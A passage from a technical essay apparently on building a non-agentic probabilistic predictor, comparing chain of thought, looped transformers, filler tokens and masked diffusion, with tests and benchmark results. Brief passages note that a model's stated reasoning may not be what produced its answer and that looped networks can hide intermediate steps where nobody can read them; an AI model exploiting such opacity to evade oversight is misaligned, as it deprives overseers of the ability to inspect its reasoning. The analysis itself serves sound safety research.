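| One correct answer | Change the random seed or the starting state | Answers scatter widely or settle on several values |
| One correct answer | Compare short and long runs | The answer keeps drifting, or grows more confident without getting more accurate |
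| One correct answer | Compare with an exact posterior on a toy problem | The answer is stable but wrong |
| Statements weighed for truth | Insert a false intermediate result | Later steps build on it |
| Training blind to consequences | Audit the objective, the updates and the choice of saved versions | Any of them depends on what the answers lead to |
| Reasoning people can inspect | Replace a stated reason with its opposite | The answer stays the same when it should change |

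The seed test needs some tolerance, because a predictor that averages over sampled explanations will vary a little. If single samples have a standard deviation of 0.2, averages of 100 independent samples should have a standard deviation of about 0.02. If the variation doesn't shrink this way, the samples share something they shouldn't. Fixing the seed makes identical queries agree but only hides the variation, so testers should change the seed even if the deployed system never does. Because of this variation, the memory test should also compare averages over many runs before and after the unrelated queries.

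In the insertion test, the false result must go into the working, where it is an error the predictor should remove. If it were in the question, the predictor would have to account for it instead. The question must also remain available at every step, because the error can't be corrected without it.

A toy problem should have an exact answer and an adjustable length. Suppose a yes-or-no message passes through n people, each of whom reverses it with probability 0.1. The chance that it arrives unchanged is (1 + 0.8^n) / 2, which is 0.90 for one person, 0.66 for five and 0.51 for twenty. A tester can lengthen the chain until the predictor goes wrong, or insert a false value after the fifth person and see whether the final answer recovers. Comparing the predictor's answers with the exact ones is essential, because a predictor that always answers 0.5 would pass the memory, seed, length and insertion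 tests. Bengio and colleagues point out that a constant predictor even satisfies their formal definition of indifference to consequences.

They also suggest testing whether answers survive paraphrase and translation, respect entailment and contradiction, and distinguish "X is true" from "someone said X". They admit, however, that it is hardly possible to certify from outside behaviour that training meets their formal condition, so most of the evidence has to come from an audit.

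### How ordinary chain of thought does

Chain of thought passes the memory test if every query starts with an empty context. A chat session fails it because earlier replies stay in the input.

It does worse at giving a unique answer. In the game with ten numbered options, runs with identical histories named all ten between them. Averaging over every possible chain would give a single number, but training on human text does not guarantee that this number is the posterior.

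*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) measured how far seven reasoning models fall short of coherence. Each problem gave a model some records, such as the past accuracy of several news sources. In separate calls, Potash asked for the probability of a claim, the probability that a source was careful, and the probability of the claim if the source was careful and if it wasn't. Combining the last two sets of answers, as in the sprinkler example, should give the same probability as the direct answer. Potash also computed the true probability for every problem.

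GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had the smallest average gaps between their direct and combined answers, at 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest, 0.37 in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)), which is about nine points for probabilities near 50%. A small gap didn't guarantee accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers missed the truth by 0.34 in log-odds on average, about four times its gap of 0.08. All seven models were nearly consistent on the simplest problems, plain calculations with every number given. The gaps grew when the evidence was given in words or the claim had several linked parts, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was persistently off even on some problems that stated every number.

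Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate unstable answers from inconsistent ones. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26, so measuring only the average would have missed the difference between them. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging across wordings would remove much of the problem. Gemini's gaps persisted across wordings, so asking again would not fix them.

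Longer reasoning didn't improve coherence. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while three less coherent ones used 4,400 to 7,200. Comparing different models is a poor test of length, but Potash also found no relation between length and coherence when the same model reasoned for longer or shorter on the same question. A proper test would set the length deliberately. The drift that He and colleagues measured is more direct evidence of failure, since their models tended to move further in the direction they already favoured.

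The result of the insertion test depends on the model. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, two wrong drafts barely affected Gemini 3 Pro but cut GPT-OSS-20B's score by more than half. A strong model can evidently remove most planted errors, but the method doesn't ensure that it will. When a model samples "the bridge is safe", the next step receives that sentence without an estimate of how likely it is to be true.

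Whether a model meets the training requirement depends on how its developers trained it. Training on human feedback fails the requirement because it rewards answers for their effect on raters. Scoring answers to mathematics problems against a fixed key doesn't reward anything that happens after deployment, but it does reward the reasoning text for its effect on the score.

Chain of thought is the easiest method to inspect because anyone can read the text, but the text may not be the reasoning that produced the answer. If a tester reverses a stated reason and the answer doesn't change, either the model had other sufficient reasons or the reasoning that determined the answer happened outside the text.

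## Working out how many serial steps a question needs

A predictor that stops writing out its reasoning loses the serial steps that the writing provided. Its designer has to replace them, but may not need as many. Some questions that take a thousand written steps need only ten serial steps if the network works on many parts at once.

Suppose a file contains 1,025 records in shuffled order, and each record except the last in the chain names the next one. Finding the record 1,024 links after the first by following the links one at a time takes 1,024 lookups, and each lookup depends on the result of the one before. A model that writes down one record per step therefore needs 1,024 steps.

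The shortcut is to update every record at once. In the first round, each record looks up the record it points to and copies that record's pointer, so it now points two links ahead. In the next round, each record does the same with its new pointer, so it points four links ahead. (Pointers that reach the end of the chain stay on the last record.) The jump doubles every round, so after 10 rounds it covers 2^10 = 1,024 links. This takes about ten times as many lookups in total, roughly 10,000, but only 10 have to happen one after another.

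### What one forward pass can compute

Complexity theorists separate total work from serial steps by studying circuits. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes some 0s and 1s and outputs a single 0 or 1. The circuit's size is its number of gates, which measures total work. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which measures serial steps, because gates that don't depend on each other's outputs can run at the same time.

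A transformer with a fixed number of layers behaves like a shallow circuit, because its depth stays the same however long the input gets. The problems that such circuits can solve form the class TC0. The circuits have a fixed depth, use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, and have a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. A majority gate outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1, and it can handle any number of inputs in one step. TC0 includes multiplying long numbers and sorting long lists. It probably doesn't include following a long chain of links or tracking five cups through a long series of shuffles.

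The proof that fixed-depth transformers cannot go beyond TC0 allows the precision of the network's numbers to grow with the logarithm of the input length, to about 20 bits for a million tokens. If the precision stays constant as the input grows, the network is weaker still. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) places such networks in AC0, a class without majority gates, even when they have plenty of blank tokens to use as workspace.

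The limit also concerns inputs that grow without bound, so it doesn't stop a particular network from solving a problem up to some length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) calculates how many layers are enough for graph connectivity, the problem of whether a path leads from one point in a graph to another. It finds that 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers for 2.1 billion. However, the construction also appends n³ blank tokens to the input for n points. That is about two million tokens for 128 points but about 10^28 for 2.1 billion, so only the smaller case is practical.

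The claim that connectivity lies outside TC0 rests on a conjecture. Theorists have proved that fixed-depth transformers stay inside TC0, but the papers discussed here only assume that TC0 is smaller than the classes above it. Such assumptions now need a date, because long-standing conjectures are being settled. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about circuits that add and multiply. He also reported that the two companies had recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many researchers had relied on, and that P ≠ NP was still open. Neither result bears directly on TC0, but the refutation shows that a widely held conjecture can be false.

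### Written steps compared with loops

In this theory, a short chain of thought adds little to what a model can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal show that if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model stays inside TC0. If the number can grow as any fixed power of the input length, the model can solve everything in P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If chain of thought is removed and not replaced, the model can therefore, in principle, no longer solve the problems in P that lie outside TC0.

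A looped network can do much more if it loops a logarithmic number of times. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for connectivity, the network keeps a table of which pairs of points are joined by a path of at most a certain length. Each round doubles that length by checking for a midpoint that links two shorter paths. For 1,024 points, this takes 10 rounds of a two-layer block, plus 18 layers that run once. A single chain of similar links is easier to follow. According to *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025), one layer can follow p links if it loops ⌊log₂ p⌋ + 2 times, which is 12 loops for 1,024 links.

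Loops can also imitate chain of thought. Saunshi and colleagues prove that a looped transformer can reproduce m written steps in m loops. The input ends with m blank tokens. In each loop, the network internally computes the token the original model would have written, fills in one blank with it, and uses it in the next loop. The proof covers only chains in which the model always picks its most likely token, but for those, the looped model loses no computational power by not writing text. However, a network that worked this way would still be conditioning on its own earlier outputs, and they would be inside the network, where nobody could read them.

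A designer can also move only part of the reasoning into the loops. In the construction from *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026), the network loops L times for every token it writes. This cuts the number of written tokens, and the length of text the network has to look back on, by a factor of L. With L = 10, a chain of 10,000 tokens shrinks to 1,000, but the amount of serial computation stays the same because each token stands for ten steps. The length of the visible text is then a poor measure of how much the model computed, which is a reason to measure opaque serial depth instead. Zhou and Lu assume that the right intermediate values are already in the network's memory at the start, and they don't count the computation needed to put them there. They also conjecture that a large L would make training difficult, since the training text would include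 only every L-th step.

Loops save the most steps when a computation is wide, meaning that many of its operations can run in parallel. Xu and Sato (2025) show in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* that the number of written steps a model needs grows with the number of gates in a circuit, while the number of loops grows with the number of layers. A calculation with 1,000 layers of 1,000 gates would take about a million written steps but about 1,000 loops. However, the looped network needs more parameters as the number of gates grows, while the chain-of-thought model does not. In a small experiment on combining 64 operations, much like the cup shuffles, a looped network reached 100% accuracy with 6 loops. The chain-of-thought model needed 32 written steps, and 16 were not enough.

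The table shows the problems each method can solve as the number of steps grows. TC1 and AC1 are like TC0 and AC0, except that the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length.

| Method | Fixed number of steps | About log n steps | Polynomially many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Within TC0 | Within TC0 | P |
| Loops with blank tokens | TC0 | TC1 | P |
| Masked diffusion with constant precision | AC0 | AC1 | P |

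The advantage of loops in the middle column is real only if TC1 is larger than TC0, which is another conjecture.

### What random sampling adds

A chain of thought can include random draws, but a looped network normally computes its latent state without them. This may be a disadvantage for a predictor, because its answer is a weighted sum over more explanations than it could list.

Counting is the simplest problem of this kind. Given 50 yes-or-no facts and a list of conditions, each requiring some of the facts to be true and others false, the task is to count how many of the 2^50 combinations (about a quadrillion) meet at least one condition. Checking them all would take too long, but a well-designed random sample will very likely give an estimate within 1% in a reasonable time. Xu and Sato note that nobody knows a deterministic method with a comparable guarantee.

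They prove that a chain of thought with polynomially many steps can make such estimates for some problem where no polynomial number of deterministic loops can. The proof assumes that randomness is necessary for at least one problem of this type. Many theorists think this is probably false, because they expect every efficient randomised method to have an efficient deterministic counterpart. For now, though, the randomised methods are often the only efficient ones available.

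The benefit here comes from the random numbers, which don't have to be supplied as text. Svete and Sabharwal study looped transformers that receive random noise from outside at every loop in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025). A predictor could use such noise to draw many explanations independently and average the results, as in the sprinkler example, without treating one draw as evidence for the next.

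### Denoising and blank tokens

Masked diffusion, which starts from blanked-out text, can fill in several blanks per round, so it can also work on many parts of a problem at once. Svete and Sabharwal prove that it can solve the same problems as looped transformers that are given noise and blank tokens, with one round of denoising per loop and a modest difference in workspace. In one of their examples, a model takes eleven steps to evaluate an arithmetic expression one part at a time, but three when it evaluates independent parts together.

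This works only if the model can choose which positions to fill in next. If the order is random, the position of the final answer might come up first, before any intermediate results exist. A model that predicts every blank perfectly, whatever is already filled in, must therefore be able to answer the question in a single pass, so the later rounds add no power. A model that chooses its own order can solve the easy parts first and build on them. Svete and Sabharwal assume a perfect choice of order, but they suspect that transformers would find it hard to learn the arithmetic needed to keep track of positions.

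These constructions also use blank tokens as workspace, and some researchers have tried using blank tokens alone. Filler tokens have no content, like a row of dots, and pause tokens are a variant with learned vectors. The software adds all of them in advance, so the model never reads its own output, which makes them attractive for a non-agentic predictor. But it also means that the network processes them in parallel, so the number of layers still limits the longest chain of steps.

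Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that a fixed-depth transformer with polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. The tokens let it check many combinations at once. To find out whether any three of 100 numbers add up to zero, for example, it could assign a token to each of the million ordered triples, check them all in parallel and combine the results. Filler tokens therefore help with questions that need a lot of parallel computation but few serial steps. If a network has too few layers for ten rounds of doubling, neither more filler tokens nor a wider network can replace the missing rounds, at least if the usual conjectures hold.

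### When there is no known shortcut

Doubling works on a chain of links because there are only 1,025 possible positions, so the network can compute in advance where two steps lead from each one. Doubling fails when there are too many possible intermediate states to compute this for each of them.

In the circuit value problem, the input describes a circuit and the values fed into it, and the question is what a particular gate outputs. For the circuit with 1,000 layers of 1,000 gates, a network that jumped two layers at a time in the same way would need a stored result for each of the 2^1000 patterns of 0s and 1s that a layer can hold. No known method avoids this for all circuits. The problem is P-complete, which means that every problem in P can be translated into this one with little computation. A method that solved it in a few parallel rounds would therefore do the same for everything in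 P, and most theorists doubt that such a method exists. Loops still reduce a million written steps to about 1,000, but no known method reduces them to anywhere near ten.

Reasoning from rules can be easy or hard in this sense, depending on the form of the rules. If every rule has the form "if A, then B", finding out whether a conclusion follows from a fact means following links, and doubling works. But if rules can have two conditions, as in "if A and B, then C", the problem is also P-complete. Svete and Sabharwal include it, under the name Horn satisfiability, in their list of problems that gain little from parallel denoising. Causes often work only in combination, so the designer of a predictor can't count on a shortcut. Many individual questions will still need only short chains of rules. If the longest chain between the evidence and the conclusion has eight links, eight rounds are enough,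 however many rules there are.

### What training finds

The theorems show that some setting of a network's weights would solve a problem, but training may not find that setting. In one case it came close. Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers, with no loops and no written reasoning, to track shuffles of five objects. They measured the longest sequence on which each network stayed at least 95% accurate, and took the best result from several training runs. The relationship between the number of layers, d, and this length, n, was close to

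d = 4.8 × log₂ n − 15.8

Each doubling of the length therefore took about five more layers. On this line, going from 6 to 24 layers raises the length from about 23 shuffles to about 310. Doubling the width of a 6-layer network added only about seven shuffles, as we would expect from the theory.

Other results are less encouraging. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained networks to follow up to 15 links around a ring of 16 points. A four-layer block that looped eight times learned the task in all five training runs. An ordinary 32-layer network, which has the same depth and eight times as many parameters, failed in all five runs. When the researchers lowered the learning rate, so that the weights changed less at each update, the 32-layer network succeeded in four. Its failures at the higher rate therefore didn't show that the task was too deep for it.

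The looped network also didn't seem to discover doubling. Sesodia and colleagues trained simple classifiers on its latent state and found that they could read the points along the route one after another as the loops went on, which looks more like following the chain link by link than doubling the jump. On a ring of 32 points, where going backwards no longer offers a shorter route, the best of three runs followed six links and the other two followed one at most. By the formula from Saunshi and colleagues, a single layer could follow 15 links of a similar kind in five loops. A designer who sets the number of steps by the shortest known method may therefore give a trained network too few.

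The architecture can also rule out a shortcut. Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, tested a small looped network on whether one point in a graph can be reached from another. Each point could attend only to its direct neighbours, so information moved one link per loop and the network could not use doubling. Accuracy stayed at chance until the number of loops matched the number of links, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. On a task in ordinary text, accuracy rose gradually and levelled off below that.

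These networks are tiny by current standards, so we can't infer from the experiments how many steps a frontier model can manage without writing. They do suggest a way to estimate how many a given predictor needs. Nobody can write down the circuit for most real questions, but a tester can raise the number of steps on questions of known difficulty and see where accuracy stops improving. Letting the network determine the number of steps is riskier. When Chen let a looped network learn when to stop, it used hardly any more loops on problems deeper than those in training, and its accuracy fell to chance on problems with eight or more links.

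## Adding steps by repeating layers: looped transformers

The looped networks in the last section were tiny and mostly solved puzzles. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first large one for ordinary language. The model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens of general text, code and scientific writing.

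### How Huginn works

Huginn has only eight layers, in three groups. Two entry layers turn the input tokens, x, into vectors, e. Four middle layers form the block that repeats. Two exit layers turn the final state into probabilities for the next token. If P, R and C stand for the three groups, a run with r loops computes

e = P(x)

s_0 = random noise

s_i = R(e, s_(i−1)), for i = 1, 2, ..., r

p = C(s_r)

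The state s contains one vector of 5,280 numbers for each input token. At the start of every loop, Huginn joins each vector to the matching vector in e, and a learned matrix shrinks the pair back to 5,280 numbers, which then enter the four layers. Every loop uses the same weights, so extra loops take time but add no parameters. With 32 loops, the input passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

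Feeding e back in at every loop keeps the question available, so the network can correct errors in its state. Starting from noise encourages the block to learn to reach a good answer from any state. If every run began from the same state, the network could come to rely on it. Geiping and colleagues chose both features to stabilise the loop and to encourage it to settle on a state that doesn't depend on where it began.

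The number of loops varies during training so that the network works at many depths. For an average of about r̄ loops, the software draws a number τ from a normal distribution with mean log(r̄) − 1/8 and standard deviation 1/2. It then draws from a Poisson distribution with mean e^τ and adds 1. When r̄ is 32, about half the draws are below 30 loops and roughly one in twenty are above 64. To save memory, training traces errors back through only the last eight loops.

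### What the loops added

The same trained network can run with any number of loops. These are the percentages of questions it answered correctly on three multiple-choice tests: ARC-Challenge (hard school science questions), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and SciQ (easier science questions).

| Loops | Layers crossed | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 24.1 | 29.3 | 47.1 |
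| 4 | 20 | 28.0 | 43.5 | 80.0 |
| 8 | 36 | 35.2 | 58.5 | 92.1 |
| 16 | 68 | 37.7 | 64.7 | 93.9 |
| 32 | 132 | 38.2 | 65.2 | 93.5 |

Guessing would score 25 on all three. Most of the gain comes in the first eight loops, and there is almost none after sixteen. With a single loop, Huginn hardly improved on hard tasks between 180 billion and 800 billion training tokens, so whatever it learned about them in that time helped only when it ran more loops.

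Geiping and colleagues also trained an ordinary model with as many parameters as Huginn on the same first 180 billion tokens. The ordinary model solved about 2% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Huginn solved about 10%. This isn't a fair test of looping, because training Huginn took roughly as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. In their abstract, they compare Huginn to a model with 50 billion parameters, but that figure is also based on computation. Huginn was about as accurate as the first generation of OLMo, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters, and less accurate than the later generations.

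A bigger problem is that Huginn's loops were a poor substitute for written reasoning, which a predictor has to do without. Huginn wrote out its reasoning on those mathematics problems, so it had both loops and chain of thought. It did much worse when *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) instructed it not to write any reasoning. The paper also looked for intermediate results of arithmetic in the latent state and found little sign of them, though its methods could have missed some.

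Later models got more from fewer loops. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Wang, Bengio and colleagues trained two models called Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens. Each model sends its state through its whole stack of layers four times. The version with 1.4 billion parameters has 24 layers, so its state passes through 96 layers in total. The version with 2.6 billion parameters has 48, for a total of 192. Ouro's training scores the prediction after every loop, whereas Huginn's scores only the prediction after the last loop.

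The smaller Ouro matched Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model almost three times its size, on most tests. It did far better on MATH500, a set of competition problems (82.4% against 59.6%), and worse on MMLU, which depends heavily on factual knowledge (67.4% against 73.2%). The two models had different training data, so loops may not explain all of these differences. But in controlled experiments, looped and ordinary networks both stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter, and the looped ones were much better at combining facts. Loops seem to improve reasoning without adding knowledge, which suits a predictor that has the relevant facts and needs to work out what follows from them.

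### Why larger models have used fewer loops

Huginn used 32 loops and Ouro used four. Two larger models from 2026, LoopCoder-v2 with 7 billion parameters and Loopie with 20 billion, use two loops. The main reason for using fewer loops is that running a block four times takes as much computation as running four different blocks, but four different blocks can learn more.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the difference. They trained 116 small models in which every input crossed 20 layers, but the looped models used fewer distinct layers and repeated some of them two, four or eight times. The results fitted a formula for how large an ordinary model would have to be to predict text equally well:

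equivalent parameters = N_once + r^0.46 × N_looped

N_once counts the parameters that run once, and N_looped counts those that run r times. An exponent of 1 would mean that repeating a block helps as much as adding new ones, and an exponent of 0 would mean that repeating it doesn't help at all. The exponent is 0.46, so four loops are equivalent to about 1.9 distinct blocks and eight loops to about 2.6. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four loops performed like an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion.

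The exponent depends on how the model is trained and designed. It fell to 0.38 when Schwethelm and colleagues traced errors back through only the last few loops, as Huginn's training does, and rose to 0.65 when they gave the network several parallel channels for carrying its state between loops. The exponent is also based on how well a model predicts general text, which depends a lot on stored facts, so loops are probably worth more for a task that consists mainly of reasoning.

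Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, reached a similar conclusion at a larger scale. Loopie is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token uses only part of the network, about 2 billion of its 20 billion parameters. When they varied the number of loops in a small version, the second loop helped most relative to adding layers. They argue that the computation for a third or fourth loop is better used on a bigger model or more data. With two loops, Loopie overtook an ordinary model with 30 billion parameters after about 600 billion training tokens. In the same training time, Loopie's layers did about 1.42 times as much arithmetic as the ordinary model's, because storing fewer layers freed up memory, which let the hardware run more efficiently. Part of Loopie's advantage therefore comes from good engineering and might not carry over to other hardware.

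*Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) seems to show the opposite, since the best number of loops grew with the training budget. For a model with 140 million parameters, it rose from 2 to 10 as the budget grew 64-fold. But these experiments kept the number of parameters fixed, so the alternative to more loops was more data, whereas Schwethelm and colleagues compared loops with additional layers. Both results can hold, because loops are a good use of extra computation only if the model has to stay small.

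Loops also make training unstable. Zhu and colleagues started with eight loops and cut them to four after the training error repeatedly spiked. Prairie and colleagues explain this kind of failure with a simplified loop that leaves out the attention and the other nonlinear parts:

h_(t+1) = A h_t + B e

Here h is the state, and A and B are learned matrices. If A stretches some part of the state by 10% per loop, that part is 21 times as large after 32 loops. If A shrinks it by 10% per loop, only 3% of the original remains, and the re-injected question, e, dominates. In the Parcae experiments, the runs that failed had learned an A that stretches. The Parcae design allows only an A that shrinks, and it trained stably at learning rates that made earlier designs fail. It has been tested at up to 1.3 billion parameters, so instability may not be a permanent obstacle to using more loops.

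Loops slow a model down because each one has to wait for the one before. *LoopCoder-v2* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this delay. In the second loop, each token starts from its own embedding (the vector that stands for the token) plus the first-loop state of the token to its left. That state already exists when the model writes its next token, so both loops can run at the same time. The researchers trained separate models with one, two, three and four loops and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The one-loop model fixed 43.0% of the bugs, the two-loop model 64.4%, the three-loop model 27.6% and the four-loop model 22.4%.

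Yang and colleagues blame the shortcut for this result, so it may not be strong evidence against a third loop in general. With the shortcut, every extra loop gives each token its neighbour's state instead of its own. The harm from this mismatch stays about the same from loop to loop, while the benefit of each loop shrinks. A predictor that returns one number doesn't need to generate a next token, so there is little reason to use the shortcut.

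Most of these arguments concern the cost of building a good chatbot, which can get its remaining serial steps by writing out its reasoning. LoopCoder-v2 still depends on written reasoning. Training the two-loop model to produce it raised the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 35.4% to 62.3%. For a predictor that can't write out its reasoning, a third or tenth loop may be worth the extra computation even when a chatbot developer would rather add more layers.

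### Adding loops to a finished model

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so designers would like to loop one that already exists. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, tried this without changing any weights. Simply repeating the middle layers usually made the model worse, because the later layers had only ever received the result of one pass. What worked better was to take K smaller steps towards roughly the same place. If g(x) is the result of sending the state x through the repeated layers, each step is

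x_(k+1) = (1 − 1/K) x_k + (1/K) g(x_k)

With K = 4, each step moves the state a quarter of the way from where it is to where a full pass would take it. The preferred version also mixes in the result of a single ordinary pass. The best gains were modest. For example, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters gained 2.64 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The choice of layers mattered a great deal. In a smaller Qwen3 model, looping four middle layers raised the average score by 0.55 points, looping six lowered it by 0.82, and looping all 28 lowered it by 27.7.

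These are small improvements to what the model could already do. It was not trained to use a second pass for the next step of an argument.

### Running more loops than in training

Some looped networks learn a general method from easy problems and then, within limits, solve harder ones by running longer, which could make them especially useful.

Prairie and colleagues trained models with averages of 2 to 12 loops and ran them with up to 24. The error followed a curve that flattens out:

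error after T loops = floor + Z × exp(−z × T)

Running more loops after training mostly stopped helping once the number reached the average used in training. Further loops brought the error closer to a minimum, but only training with more loops lowered that minimum.

In other cases, extra loops reduce accuracy. In *RecurTrace*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) added a loop to a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and trained it with up to eight passes. The model answered without written reasoning, so this is a cleaner test for a predictor than Huginn's mathematics scores. On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, it got 50.0% right with one pass, 54.7% with two and 53.6% with eight. With sixteen passes, twice the maximum used in training, it got 47.5%, which is worse than without looping. Choosing the number of passes separately for each question raised accuracy to 56.9%,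 with an average of two passes.

Looped networks with the same design and training data can also differ in how well they generalise to longer inputs. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trained networks to add binary numbers and tested them on longer ones. Ordinary transformers consistently failed. The best looped networks stayed accurate far beyond the training lengths, but the accuracy of others collapsed soon after those lengths, even though the researchers scored each network at whichever loop gave its best answer. One successful training run is therefore weak evidence that the next will generalise.

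For problems on graphs, *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) proves that a trained block can have a finite range of loop counts, beyond the number used in training, over which extra loops help. Within that range, the network can solve problems up to a level of difficulty that depends on how hard the training problems were and how many loops it trained with. A designer should therefore train with about as many loops as the predictor will need, compare several training runs, and cap the number of loops it runs after training.

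### What the loops feed back

Within a single answer, Huginn feeds back a latent state and samples no token between loops, so later loops can't build on a phrase that was chosen by chance. The only randomness is the noise in the starting state, which is independent of the question. This noise could still influence the answer if the loop can settle into more than one state. Replacing it with zeros, like fixing the seed, would hide the answer's dependence on the starting state without removing it.

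A looped transformer still conditions on its own samples when it generates text. Huginn draws a token after each looped pass and appends it to the input, just as an ordinary model does. Ouro, Loopie and LoopCoder-v2 do the same in normal use. Looping avoids self-conditioning only if the system stops after the last loop and reads off a probability, for instance by comparing the scores of "yes" and "no".

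Even then, the state could hold an early leaning that the network treats as evidence, or a hidden chain of thought like the one in Saunshi and colleagues' proof. Re-injecting the question helps because every loop can check the state against the question, but not all looped models do this. Ouro passes on only the state, so later loops can't recover anything about the question that the first pass loses.

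A state that serves as a working position should also settle. Geiping and colleagues followed Huginn's state through up to 128 loops and found that it settled for many tokens. For some tokens in harder questions it moved in circles, and for others it drifted steadily in one direction, which the network might use to count its loops. If the state is still moving when the loop ends, the answer may depend on the number of loops.

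### Looping and then choosing from fixed options

Typed decision models are closer to what a predictor needs. They take context, a question and a list of possible answers, and return a probability for each answer without generating any text. Software uses them for tasks like sorting messages or checking whether a rule applies. Because they normally answer in one pass, they do poorly on questions that require several inferences in a row.

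In *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Adaptive Looping* (November 2026), Berghaus, Zela and colleagues added loops to six such models with 0.4 to 4 billion parameters. They repeated roughly the middle third of the layers, using the same kind of small steps as Chen and colleagues, but also trained the whole model to use them. At every training step, the model answered with one, two, three and four passes, and training reduced the average error of the four answers.

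The main test used short stories made up of statements about the relative positions of objects, such as "the lamp is left of the chair". The model had to work out the relation between two objects that might be several statements apart. Training stories had at most five statements, and the harder test stories had six to ten. The table shows four of the six models on the harder stories. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the probability the model gave each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. It runs from 0 for a perfect answer to 2 for complete confidence in a wrong one.

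| Model | Accuracy, one pass | Accuracy, four passes | Brier score, one pass | Brier score, four passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von (0.4 billion) | 70.6% | 85.7% | 0.404 | 0.198 |
| Ettin (1 billion) | 80.2% | 90.7% | 0.292 | 0.134 |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion) | 57.7% | 60.2% | 0.532 | 0.506 |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 62.0% | 72.1% | 0.507 | 0.393 |

The one-pass models were trained separately with the same data and settings. Von's one-pass version still performed worse than the looped one when given as much training computation, or when given more data. Using separate layers for each pass nearly matched the looped version, but nearly doubled the number of parameters.

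The fall in the Brier scores is the most important result here. If looping only made a network more confident in its first guess, without making it more accurate, its Brier score would get worse. In these tests, the probabilities and the accuracy both improved for all six models.

Von and Ettin are encoders, in which every position can draw on the positions after it as well as before it. In the Qwen3 models, as in most chatbots, each position can draw only on earlier ones. The encoders gained more from looping and were more accurate on these stories, although they are mostly smaller. The models differ in other ways too, so the direction of attention may not be the reason. Still, backward-only attention is mainly useful for generating text, so a predictor that doesn't generate text can do without it.

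Berghaus and colleagues also found that the gain depends on repeating the whole block. Repeating each layer in place before moving on to the next, as Loopie does, did not produce it. This makes sense if the benefit comes from serial reasoning, because a result from the last layer can return to the first only when the whole block repeats. Gao and colleagues preferred Loopie's order because it worked better on general benchmarks after long training, but it may be a bad choice for a predictor even if it is good for chatbots.

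The step rule limits how far such a model can reason. With K passes, each moves the state 1/K of the way, so more passes trace the same path in finer steps and approach a fixed end point, rather than continuing to add steps of reasoning. This probably explains why eight passes, twice the training maximum, worked slightly better than four. Berghaus and colleagues measured the chain length at which accuracy falls halfway from its ceiling to chance. For Von, it rose from 6.4 statements to 9.6. On nine test sets unlike the training data, Von's average accuracy rose only from 50.9% to 54.1%, and some models got worse on individual sets.

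A designer could turn such a model into a predictor by offering it two options, "true" and "false", and reading off the probability of "true". The answer would depend only on the query, and no sample would enter the computation. Whether that probability is close to the posterior would depend on the training.

### Refining a whole workspace at once

*From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, October 2026) presents a model that keeps the idea of a chain of thought but drops its sequential order. The model has a workspace of 64 slots, each holding a vector. The slots start with the same learned values for every question. A transformer updates all of them together, with the question as input each time. The main version does this twice.

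After the first round, the model predicts a mean and a spread for the content of each slot. It feeds the means back into the workspace instead of random draws, which keeps sampling noise out of the refinement. After the last round, it can draw the final contents at random or use the means again. It then writes its answer one token at a time, which reintroduces self-conditioning. A predictor would need to replace this writing step with a scoring step like the one in the typed decision models.

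If the evidence is split between two explanations, the average of their vectors may not represent either one, much as the average of two routes around a lake runs through the water. Computing the posterior requires a weighted average of the *answers* under each explanation, rather than an average of the vectors.

The results don't yet show that the workspace can replace written reasoning. On four programming tests, the model averaged 63.6%, compared with 63.2% for the same base model trained to write out its reasoning. But a version trained to answer without reasoning scored 62.7%, so these tests hardly require any. More rounds didn't help much in a simpler version without the feedback of means, which averaged 62.9% with one round, 63.2% with three and 61.7% with eight. The clear benefit was that the first token of the answer arrived about 36 times sooner than with written reasoning.

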